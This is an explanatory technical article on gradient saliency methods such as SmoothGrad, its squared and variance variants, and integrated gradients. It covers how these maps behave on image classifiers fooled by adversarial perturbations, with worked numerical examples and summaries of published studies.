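Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this version SmoothGrad-Squared. They point out that the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe it, yet the open-source code for SmoothGrad uses it by default. They also tested VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies instead of their mean. Here is what each version gives for the example at σ = 0.05:

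| Map | Value at the original image |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6 |
| Signed average (SmoothGrad as published) | 1 |
| Average of absolute values | 3.2 |
| Signed average, then squared | 1 |
| Squares, then averaged (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 13.5 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 12.5 |

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared is the squared SmoothGrad map plus the VarGrad map. Hooker and colleagues tested these methods by removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining the network. They found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed a random ranking of pixels, while SmoothGrad's signed average did worse than a single gradient.

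Papers use SG² for two different quantities. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) uses it for averaging the signed gradients and then squaring the result, and uses SG-SQ for squaring before averaging. Other papers use SG² for squaring first. In this example, the two quantities differ by a factor of 13.5.

Squaring preserves the ripple's contribution to the average but loses the direction in which to push the pixel. It also makes a ripple look the same as a steady slope. A steady slope of 3.7 would give the same mean square of about 13.5, but it would move the score by 1.8 over a step of 0.5, while the function in the example can move it by no more than 0.55. A bright pixel on a squared map therefore means that the score is steep somewhere nearby, which doesn't guarantee that an attacker can keep changing the score by pushing the pixel further in the same direction.

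### How many samples are enough

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the expected map, which is the exact average used so far, from the empirical map, which averages a finite set of samples. In the one-pixel example, the gradient has a standard deviation of about 3.5 across noisy copies. An average of 50 copies then has a standard error of 0.5, so the smoothed gradient would typically fall between 0.5 and 1.5. With the 15 copies that Hooker and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.9, nearly as large as the exact value. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1,250 copies.

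A map can stop changing visibly long before its entries are accurate, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels. The remaining errors matter more when estimating ℓ∞ vulnerability, which involves summing the absolute values of all the entries, so random errors don't cancel. With few samples, the sum tends to be too large for the smoothed classifier, and it still doesn't measure the vulnerability of the deployed classifier.

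Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) present a faster method, SmoothDiff, in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. It breaks the expected derivative down across the network and smooths only the nonlinear units that cause the fluctuations. They report a speedup of more than a hundredfold. A precise map of the smoothed classifier therefore takes less computation, but the smoothed classifier still differs from the original as much as before.

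Taking more samples also doesn't fix the problem that some noisy copies are not valid images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. For a pixel that is already fully black or white, half of the noisy values fall outside it. An attacker could not submit such images, but SmoothGrad still includes their gradients in the average.

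Zhou and colleagues attribute the speckle that remained in one map after 100 samples to the invalid values, although sampling error could also have caused some of it. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level according to its distance from the nearer end of the valid range, so a pixel at either end gets no noise. AdaptGrad therefore averages gradients over more realistic images, but it smooths different pixels at different scales, which makes their brightness in the map harder to compare.

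### SmoothGrad as a filter

Any noise level removes some ripples and keeps others. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this with Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how often the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the image is.

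Taking the gradient multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so fast waves dominate a plain gradient map even when they barely change the score. In the example, the ripple contributes 5 of the 6 units of gradient although it can never shift the score by more than 0.05. Averaging over noise shrinks fast waves most. Together, the two effects form a band-pass filter. Waves of intermediate frequency dominate the map because very slow waves have small gradients and averaging cancels very fast ones.

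We can calculate where this band lies for signed SmoothGrad. A wave sin(kx) contributes in proportion to k·exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. The period of that wave is 0.63 at σ = 0.1 and 1.26 at σ = 0.2, the second of which is longer than the whole pixel range. A user who chooses the noise level because the picture looks good also unintentionally chooses the size of the changes the map responds to.

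Different noise levels can therefore rank the same pixels differently. Add a second pixel to the example with a steady slope of 2:

| σ | Signed gradient, rippled pixel | Signed gradient, steady pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 2 |

The rippled pixel is the better target for a step of 0.01 because it moves the score by 0.052, compared with 0.020 for the other pixel. It ranks first up to σ = 0.01 but second from σ = 0.02 onwards. Both noise levels are well below the usual 10% to 20%.

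Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen for SmoothGrad-Squared, and show ResNet-50 maps that change considerably with the noise level. They also show that some pixels in signed SmoothGrad maps change sign between noise levels. An attacker who trusted the wrong sign would change that pixel's value in the wrong direction.

Their proof for the squared map, however, rests on this formula:

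E[(∇f)²] ∝ ∫ ‖ω‖² S_f(ω) exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²) dω

S_f(ω) is the squared strength of the wave with frequency ω in cycles per unit. The ripple in the example has ω = 100/2π, or about 16. With σ = 0.05, the exponential factor is exp(−50), which is practically zero. If we set the constant so that the steady slope contributes 1, the formula gives a total of about 1, but the direct calculation gave 13.5.

The disagreement comes from the order of squaring and averaging. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient at each noisy copy and then averages. The derivation in the appendix instead defines a second function, g, by smoothing the gradient with the square root of the noise density, and equates the mean squared gradient with the total of g² over all positions. But this smoothing cancels the ripple's positive and negative gradients before g is squared. The formula therefore fits a map that smooths before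 squaring, and the example shows how much that map can differ from SmoothGrad-Squared.

The formula for the signed average does not involve this step and agrees with the example. The conclusion about rankings also holds for the squared map, but for a different reason. If the steady slope is 5 instead of 2, the squared gradients without noise are 36 for the rippled pixel and 25 for the steady one. At σ = 0.05 they are 13.5 and 25. The order reverses because the original image happens to be where the ripple is steepest, and averaging includes points where it is flatter. As noise increases, the ripple's contribution settles at 12.5 instead of fading away as the formula for the squared map implies.

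Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that squaring improves scores in tests that insert or delete pixels in ranked order. For a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images, the insertion score, where higher is better, rose from 0.230 for signed SmoothGrad to 0.375 for the squared version, while the deletion score barely changed. They ranked the signed maps by the negative of the gradient, which puts strongly positive pixels last, so some of the gain may come from ignoring signs in the ranking rather than from squaring before averaging.

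One proposed remedy for inconsistent maps is to choose the noise level at which the filter best matches the classifier's own spectrum. Another, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over many noise levels. The justification for both relies on the squared formula. A simpler precaution that doesn't rely on it is to compute the signed map at several noise levels, including zero, and look for pixels that change rank or sign. The relative importance of those pixels, or the direction in which to change them, depends on how far the attacker can move the image.

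### Smoothness against faithfulness

A follow-up by Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, provides evidence on whether the speckle is real. They trained networks on four sets of images, varying only how sharply the activation function bends, from a gently curved version of the ReLU towards the ReLU itself. Sharper bends consistently produced more speckled gradient maps. All the maps were drawn the same way, so the difference must come from the networks.

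This is good evidence that at least part of the speckle describes the function the network computes, which counts against treating the speckle as measurement error that we can remove without losing information. It does not show that attackers can use the speckle, because the ripples in the function may be steep but too small to change a label.

The paper defines an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed classifiers, added up over the training images. A plain gradient map has a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the smoothed classifier is usually out of reach, so they measure something else. They compute the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for fine speckle and low for broad patches, and use the change in this number as a stand-in for the gap:

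| Network | Average frequency, plain gradient | Average frequency, SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | −27% |
| Same design, smoother activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | −3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | −6% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | −0.5% |

The values are in units of 0.0001. The first two networks were trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the other two on all of ImageNet, so the two pairs are not directly comparable.

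In the first pair, changing the activation function gave a smoother plain gradient map than applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network did, and it didn't require replacing the classifier with a surrogate at the explanation stage. This looks like the better option for someone who can choose the network, but it isn't available to someone who has to examine an existing ReLU network, because a retrained network may have different weaknesses.

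The small changes in the last two rows are weaker evidence that SmoothGrad is faithful there, because two maps can have the same average frequency and highlight entirely different pixels. For example, moving every bright spot ten pixels to the left would leave the frequency the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. They also replace gradient sizes with ranks before the analysis, which discards the overall scale needed to estimate vulnerability. For signed SmoothGrad, we can measure the gap directly instead of using frequency as a stand-in. The map is the gradient of the smoothed classifier, so we can subtract it from the plain gradient entry by entry, up to sampling error.

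### When noise moves the bright spots

Averaging works best if noise changes the brightness of each bright spot without moving it, because the changes then cancel out and the spot remains. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue that noise also moves the spots across the map, which may make averaging less effective.

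Max pooling in convolutional networks keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position. If noise makes a neighbouring value slightly larger than that one, the gradient moves to the neighbour's position.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have a similar weakness that can act over longer distances. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. These weights are also a factor in the gradient, so noise that redirects attention from one region to another redirects the gradient too. Essafouri and colleagues support this with a mathematical model that treats the parts of the input as interacting particles, in which slightly different starting points can settle into different clusters. They present the model as a reason to expect displacement in attention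 layers, not as proof that it occurs.

One study tested a weather-forecasting network that combines convolution and attention. It used gradient maps to find which parts of the high-altitude wind field influenced predicted rain around Paris, and added noise to the wind values. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1%, the centre of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six grid points. When the network ran five times in a row, each time on its own previous forecast, the shift grew to about 115 kilometres.

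When a sharp bright spot moves slightly from one noisy copy's map to the next, averaging the maps smears it into a broad patch. On an image classifier, such a patch could look like a region of moderate sensitivity, even though each noisy copy had only a few highly sensitive pixels. The kilometre figures are not an estimate for photographs, because they come from one network, one kind of weather data and noise on a single input channel.

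Essafouri and colleagues replace the pixel-by-pixel average with a Wasserstein barycentre. They treat each map as a heap of sand spread over the grid and find the single heap that can be reshaped into all the others with the least total movement, weighted by the squared distance the sand travels. If the same spot appears in nearby positions across several maps, the barycentre shows one spot somewhere in the middle instead of several faint ones. On the weather network, this method scored better than SmoothGrad on faithfulness and robustness.

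The barycentre method has serious drawbacks for finding adversarial weaknesses. It treats each map as a distribution of mass, which cannot be negative, so it first takes absolute values and then rescales every map to the same total. Taking absolute values discards the direction in which to push each pixel, and rescaling discards the sum of absolute gradients, which determines the effect of an ℓ∞ attack. One variant restores the signs by multiplying the barycentre by the plain gradient at the original input, but the product is not the gradient of the classifier or of its smoothed version. The barycentre may also place a spot between the sensitive areas of the noisy copies, at a location where none of them was sensitive.

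## Mapping a perturbation's effect pixel by pixel

After a successful attack, we have the clean image x and the perturbed image x + δ, so we can work out how much each pixel's change contributed to the wrong label. To first order, changing pixel i by δᵢ moves the margin by δᵢ times the margin's gradient with respect to that pixel.

### The procedure

1. Choose the two classes, the original label and the label that the classifier gives the perturbed image. The margin m is the original class's logit minus the wrong class's logit.
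2. Subtract the clean image from the perturbed image to get δ. Use the image that the classifier received, after any clipping and rounding.
3. Compute the margin gradient on the clean image and on the perturbed image, with the same two classes both times.
4. Multiply each gradient by δ, entry by entry, and add up the three colour values at each pixel.
5. Draw both results with one colour for negative values, another for positive values and a neutral shade for zero. Use the same scale for both.

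Pixels are negative where the attacker's change lowered the margin and so helped the attack, and positive where the change worked against it. Adding the sum of the clean-image map to the original margin gives a predicted margin for the perturbed image, which anyone can check by running the classifier on that image.

The wrong class should be the one the classifier predicts for the perturbed image. It may differ from the runner-up on the clean image or from the class with the smallest linearised distance. If several classes score higher than the original label after the perturbation, each has its own margin and map.

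### Why simpler pictures fall short

For some attacks, the first map matches an ordinary saliency map. For example, when the fast gradient sign method is used to lower the margin m, it sets δᵢ to −ε times the sign of ∂m/∂xᵢ. Multiplying δᵢ by the gradient at the clean image then gives −ε|∂m/∂xᵢ|, which is the margin's absolute-value saliency map scaled by −ε. Any new information has to come from gradients computed closer to the perturbed image.

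The difference between the saliency maps of a clean image and its perturbed version, a common comparison, shows how the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel changed, not which pixel changes moved the score. In a linear classifier, for example, each logit has the same gradient at every input, so its two maps are identical even when the attack changes the label. The comparison is worse if each map uses the predicted class's logit, because the maps are then for different classes, such as "panda" and "gibbon".

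### The exact version

A gradient at either end of the attack is only an approximation. To get an exact answer, we can move gradually from the clean image to the perturbed one. At stage t, between 0 and 1, the image is x + tδ, and by the chain rule the margin changes at the rate Σ δᵢ ∂m/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at that stage. Adding up the changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

m(x + δ) − m(x) = Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ(x + tδ) dt

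Each cᵢ is the change in the pixel's value times the average margin gradient along the line, and the contributions add up to the total change in the margin. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this integral to bound the damage any attack within a budget can do. It replaces the gradient at the image with gradients along the line because gradient masking can make the former misleading.

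The contributions are a case of integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It explains a score by moving from a baseline image, usually black, to the image of interest. Here the clean image is the baseline. The contributions add up to the change in output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They also warn against using an adversarial image as the baseline, since the map may then contain artefacts of the perturbation. That warning is sound for explaining a photograph, but here we want to see the perturbation's effects. Swapping the two images on a straight path only reverses the sign of each contribution.

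Integrated gradients are also linear in the model's output, so the map for the panda–gibbon margin is the map for the panda logit minus the map for the gibbon logit. The two maps show whether the attack mostly lowered the panda logit or mostly raised the gibbon logit, and which pixels contributed.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, apply the same decomposition to the change in loss from a clean image to a perturbed one. They point out that large positive and negative contributions can cancel when summed. The total can therefore be small even when the perturbation has large effects at individual pixels, so the positive and negative totals are worth reporting separately.

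### A two-pixel example

Suppose a classifier's margin depends on two pixel values, a and b, as

m = 1 − 2a − b²

The clean image is (0, 0) and has a margin of 1. The attacker moves it to (0.3, 0.7), where the margin is 1 − 0.6 − 0.49 = −0.09, so the label changes. The margin's gradient is (−2, −2b), which is (−2, 0) at the clean image and (−2, −1.4) at the perturbed one.

| Gradient used | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Total | Implied final margin |
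|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the clean image | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| At the perturbed image | −0.60 | −0.98 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| Averaged along the line | −0.60 | −0.49 | −1.09 | −0.09 |

The clean-image gradient assigns b no effect and predicts that the label will not change. The perturbed-image gradient correctly predicts the change of label, but it doubles b's contribution and so ranks b above a. Only the averaged gradient gives the right total and ranks a first.

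The perturbed-image gradient can also understate an input's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the input moves from 0 to 2, the gradient at 2 is zero, although this input caused the entire change in the output.

Neither pixel could have changed the label alone, because restoring a to its clean value raises the margin to 0.51 and restoring b raises it to 0.40. The pixel that contributes most is therefore not always enough for the attack by itself, and one that contributes less may still be necessary.

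### How many gradients to average

In practice we replace the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, and they recommend checking that the contributions add up to the change in output. This check matters even in the example, where dividing the line into five equal steps and using the gradient at the start of each gives a total of −0.992, which leaves the margin at 0.008 and still misses the change of label. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives the exact answer here because the gradient changes at a constant rate, which rarely happens in a real network.

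Even when the total is correct, the contributions of individual pixels can be wrong, because their errors can cancel. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point where a piecewise-linear network changes slope along a line, which lets them compute integrated gradients exactly. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks with a black baseline, using enough sample points for the total to be about right. The average error in the pixel contributions was still between 24% and 45%.

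They also counted how many points it took to bring the error reliably below 5%. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end gradients half weight, needed an average of about 92 points for two of the networks and 223 for the third. Using the gradient at the start of each step took 137 to 269. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points, and the trapezoidal rule was worse for some images. A line from a black image is also much longer than a line to an adversarial one, so an attack may need a different number of points. A safe approach is to double the number of points until both the total and the individual contributions stop changing.

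The gradient can change a lot even along a short line. When Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the line from an image to a version perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, the line crossed many linear pieces of the network, and the gradients along it differed from the one at the clean image by more than 250% on average. However, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found in *The Odds are Odd* that the margin typically changed at a nearly constant rate along the line to a strong adversarial image. Both findings can be true of the same network, because the gradient at each pixel may vary widely while the weighted sum over all pixels stays steady, with increases at some pixels offsetting decreases at others. The clean-image gradient would then predict the label quite well but each pixel's effect badly.

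A rarer problem arises at corners, where the network's output has no gradient. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the integral may be undefined for networks with ReLUs or max functions. Crossing a corner at a single point doesn't affect the integral, but a path that runs along a corner can leave it undefined. For example, max(a, b) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because a and b are equal there. Software then has to divide the credit between them by some arbitrary rule.

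In *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023) applied nearly the whole procedure to real photographs, using CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions. They used the original photograph as the baseline and a JPEG-compressed copy as the endpoint, took 50 steps between them, and decomposed the loss instead of the margin. For one picture of a truck, heavy compression cut the probability of "truck" from 0.090 to 0.030. That drop raises the loss by 1.10, and the pixel contributions added up to 1.05.

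The maps depended on the network as well as the damage. With a ResNet-50 inside CLIP, the coloured areas clustered in a few places, while a vision transformer gave a grid pattern across the whole image. A regular pattern in a contribution map may therefore come from the way a network divides up its input. A map also needs a key, because sign conventions can differ even within one study. Here, red marks negative values, where compression raised the loss, but the totals in the tables are positive when the loss rises.

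### The path affects the split

The total change in the margin depends only on the two images, but the share assigned to each pixel also depends on the route between them, as Sarpong and Commey show. The route matters when pixels interact, but not in the two-pixel example, where a and b affect the margin separately.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first input is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit for the function's rise from 0 to 1. If the inputs change one at a time, the one that changes last gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each input half. They prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have the same starting and final values. They concede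 that preferring one split of the credit over the other is somewhat subjective.

Projected gradient descent reaches the adversarial image by a winding path. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that integrate gradients along such a path to explain the original prediction. For a finished attack, though, the classifier receives only the final image, and two attacks could reach the same image by different paths. Integrating along the straight line from the original image to the final one gives both attacks the same map. Whatever the path, every part of it must have equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that giving some parts extra weight generally breaks completeness, so if the gradients near the decision boundary were emphasised, for example, the pixel values would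 no longer add up to the change in the classifier's output.

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead assigns credit to whole regions of an image. It divides the image into a grid and repeats the attack with only some regions open to change, recording how large a perturbation the attack needs each time. A region's credit is its Shapley value, its average effect on this size over the possible combinations of other regions. Unlike the path decomposition, which explains how one particular perturbation worked, this method shows which regions let an attack succeed with a smaller perturbation. It also requires many separate attacks.

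### Smoothing the map of an adversarial image

Someone might run SmoothGrad on the perturbed image to make its map easier to read. Every noisy copy still contains the perturbation almost in full, because the noise hardly moves the image along any one direction. This is true even though the noise is much larger overall. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise at 15% of the pixel range has an ℓ2 length of about 58, compared with at most 12 for a perturbation of 8/255 per value.

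The perturbation's effect may still disappear, because the margin gradient at a noisy copy can be quite different from the gradients along the original line. When Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial images, the margin tended to shift back towards the true class, whereas noise on natural images caused no such consistent shift. A detector based on this difference caught 99% of adversarial images with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, with about 1% false alarms.

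Well-chosen noise, or another mild distortion, can often restore an adversarial image's correct label. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from adversarial images on which accuracy was zero and used such distortions to raise it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Their attacks sought the smallest successful perturbation, which leaves an image barely past the decision boundary. Larger perturbations were harder to undo, because noise strong enough to overcome them also made the object harder for the classifier to recognise.

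A SmoothGrad map of an adversarial image may therefore consist largely of gradients from copies that the classifier labels correctly. It would then show little about how the classifier behaves when it makes the mistake. A published map should include the number of noisy copies that keep the wrong label, return to the original label or get some other label. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) used this three-way count on 100 noisy copies at a time. The same count for the clean image shows how often the noise alone changes the label.

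*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) turns the count into a measure of stability. An image's persistence is the largest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of the copies, usually 70%, keep its label. In large networks, adversarial images had significantly lower persistence than natural ones on both MNIST and ImageNet. Persistence gives a rough upper limit on the noise for a SmoothGrad map, because beyond it too many copies have a different label. The share measured from 50 copies is an estimate, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the true share is 70%.

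The path decomposition offers a more direct test. If we average the margin gradient over both the noise and the line, then multiply by δ, we get contributions that add up to the perturbation's effect on the smoothed classifier. Dividing this total by the true change in the margin gives the fraction of the attack's effect that survives smoothing. For a step of 0.01 in the rippled one-pixel function, about a fifth survives. The calculation doesn't need a full set of noisy copies at every point on the line, because each copy can use its own random value of t.

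### Display choices

Even an exact decomposition can mislead if the map shows absolute values. These hide whether a pixel helped or hindered the attack, and the brightness values no longer add up to the change in the margin.

Capping at the 99th percentile affects 502 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. This may matter little when the perturbation is spread over the whole image. But if the attacker changes fewer than 1% of the pixels, more than 99% of the contributions are exactly zero, so the cap is also zero and the map is blank. A caption should give the cap and the share of the total that lies in the capped pixels.

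Rescaling causes the most trouble when it comes before a subtraction, as in the two-object pictures of Smilkov and colleagues. They scaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and coloured the difference from blue through grey to red. Gu and Tresp also use subtraction to study fooled classifiers. A small example shows what the scaling does to the margin:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
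| Gradient of the cat logit | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient of the dog logit | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Margin gradient | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Difference after scaling each map | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Pixel 3 has the strongest effect on the margin, but it comes out grey, as if it had none. Pixel 2 comes out faintly blue, which suggests that brightening it favours "dog" when it really favours "cat". The scaled picture can still show where each class's map is concentrated. Seeing what would change the label requires subtracting the raw gradients before choosing the colour scale.

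## What saliency maps show when a classifier is fooled

Most researchers who have studied fooled classifiers used a simpler method than the decomposition just described. They compared the saliency maps of the clean image and the attacked image. Some saw almost no difference, while others saw the bright area spread out or move to the pixels the attacker had changed.

### Maps that look the same

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, on photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They used the fast gradient sign method, an iterated version of it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They then computed saliency maps for the class the network predicted for each image. For every saliency method except their own, the maps of the clean photograph and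 its attacked versions looked the same.

The maps still locate the object after an attack, which could be a strength. Gu and Tresp disagree, because they think the explanation should change when the network's decision changes. But similar maps aren't necessarily wrong, since an attack on a linear classifier changes the label without changing any gradient.

Gu and Tresp's method starts from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU. Guided backpropagation produces clean outlines that hardly depend on the class. To measure this, they compared the maps for two classes in the same photograph, using photographs that contained several kinds of object. Nearly the same pixels were nonzero in both maps, but the average values differed by up to 80% of the larger one, a difference that is hidden when each map is rescaled for display.

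Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from the other's. For each colour channel, they divide the map of class k and the map of a rival class m by their own sums, subtract, and keep the positive part:

max(0, sᵏ / Σsᵏ − sᵐ / Σsᵐ)

Dividing each saliency map by its sum removes the measured difference between the two maps' averages. The method therefore relies on the maps also distributing saliency differently across pixels, and its result is not the margin gradient.

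The new map highlighted the head in a clean photograph of a sheepdog, but the background and parts of the body in the attacked versions. In a photograph of a vulture, it still highlighted the head when an attack failed, but when an attack changed the label to "kite", it highlighted the wings instead.

These shifts may not mean that the attack changed the class maps. If an attack left both maps unchanged and only changed which class won, subtracting the loser's map from the winner's would still highlight completely different pixels before and after the attack, because no pixel can be positive in both k − m and m − k. The failed attacks also fit this explanation, since the winning class stayed the same. To find out whether the attack changed the maps, we would have to subtract the same two classes' maps in the same order for both images.

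Gu and Tresp also tested the maps without relying on visual inspection. They took images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, disrupted the pixels that a map ranked highest for the wrong label, and measured how often the correct label came back. Using their maps restored accuracy better than using the others, although disrupting too many pixels destroyed the object and lowered accuracy again. Only the comparison between maps is informative here, because Dziedzic and Krishnan found that mild distortions often restore the correct label of such images anyway.

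They present this as a test of maps and not as a defence, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know about their method.

### Maps that change

Kotyan and Vargas (2021) came to a different conclusion in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, where "attention" is a metaphor for the area that a map highlights. They used projected gradient descent and a pixel attack to attack a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack makes large changes to a few pixels and doesn't use the network's gradients.

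They drew guided-backpropagation maps and Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer produces many grids of values, called feature channels. For class t, Grad-CAM computes

Hᵗ = ReLU(Σ αq Aq)

where Aq is the grid for channel q and αq is the average gradient of the class's score over that grid. The grid is coarse, for example 7 by 7 in a ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 images, so an enlarged Grad-CAM map shows regions and not individual pixels.

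The results depended on the attack, the map and the class:

| Map | Class shown | Projected gradient descent | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Original | Spreads out | Hardly changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Wrong | Spreads out | Shifts to the altered pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Original | Strongly distorted | Hardly changes |
| Grad-CAM | Wrong | Moves close to the original class's map of the clean image | Shifts towards or away from the altered pixels |

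Kotyan and Vargas compared example pictures by eye, without a numerical measure of change, so the table records tendencies.

They were testing a hypothesis from *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) that adversarial changes work by disturbing the saliency map. Vargas and Su had drawn what they called propagation maps rather than saliency maps, by subtracting the feature channels of the attacked image from those of the clean image at every layer of a ResNet. In one successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image, changing a single pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid.

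Failed attacks often looked much like successful ones. The effect of one changed pixel spread strongly through the network and reduced the confidence from 99% to 52%, while the effect of another spread in a similar way but reduced it only from 100% to 99%. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also similar, except that the failures tended to lie further from the centre of the image. The size of a change inside the network, like a plain picture of a perturbation, doesn't show how much the change affects the margin.

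Their test of location is more useful for reading saliency maps. After each successful one-pixel attack, they applied the same change to a neighbouring pixel and, separately, to a random one:

| Network | Success at a neighbouring pixel | Success at a random pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 31.3% | 3.1% |
| LeNet | 33.1% | 4.9% |

On these small images, about a third of the attacks still worked when moved by one pixel. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in small areas that the network processes together, not in single pixels. A smeared patch around a sensitive pixel in a SmoothGrad map is therefore not entirely an artefact.

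In the third study, *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), Chang, Sun and colleagues attacked convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 but took the saliency maps from ALBEF, a separate model that matches images with text. For each word in a description, such as "airplane" or "sky", they mapped the parts of the image that ALBEF linked to that word.

The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the maps in only a few places, while the fast gradient sign method at 16/255 caused larger changes. In two aeroplane images that the classifier now labelled "bird", the link to "airplane" weakened. In one of them, the "wings" area also moved and the link to "sky" grew stronger.

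Chang and colleagues infer that the fooled classifier relies heavily on the concepts "body" and "sky", because ALBEF's scores for these words shifted most. But their maps show how the perturbation affected ALBEF, which had a different training set and design from the classifier, so they can't establish what the classifier relies on. Testing the claim would require changing the sky or the aeroplane's body and measuring the classifier's margin.

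### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare maps of the same class. Gu and Tresp mapped whichever class the network predicted. When Kotyan and Vargas did the same, using Grad-CAM on images attacked with projected gradient descent, the bright region also stayed in place. They saw the strong distortion when they kept mapping the original class after the attack changed the prediction. A map of the predicted class can therefore look stable while the maps of the original and new classes each change a great deal.

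The map may also depend on whether it is computed from a class's probability or its logit. Kotyan and Vargas use probabilities, so an attack that raises the wrong class's logit can change the original class's map even if the gradient of the original class's logit stays the same.

How far the map shifts also depends on the kind of attack. If an attack strongly alters a few pixels, the map can shift toward them, but a change spread over the whole image has no small region for the map to shift toward. Perturbation size may matter too. Chang and colleagues saw larger shifts under the fast gradient sign method than under the smaller Carlini–Wagner perturbations, but the attack method also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

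Guided-backpropagation maps spread out under projected gradient descent in the CIFAR-10 study but looked unchanged under similar attacks on ImageNet. The networks, image sizes and attack budgets all differed, and a change that is obvious on a 32 by 32 image may be hard to see on a larger one. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so we can't say which factor caused the difference.

A saliency map can show a bright area for the wrong class even when the attack failed. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) includes Grad-CAM maps of the attacker's chosen class for failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the maps for failed attacks highlight regions that supported the class, but not enough for the classifier to choose it. The paper uses such maps only to illustrate location, and notes that Grad-CAM measures neither the size of the attack's gradient nor what caused the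 label to change.

### Why perturbations spread beyond the object

Adversarial perturbations that stop a classifier from labeling an image as a bird usually alter the background as well as the bird. In ℓ∞ attacks, this is because the norm limits only the size of the change to each pixel, so an attack can alter every pixel. ℓ2 perturbations also extend beyond the object, even though every changed pixel adds to their norm.

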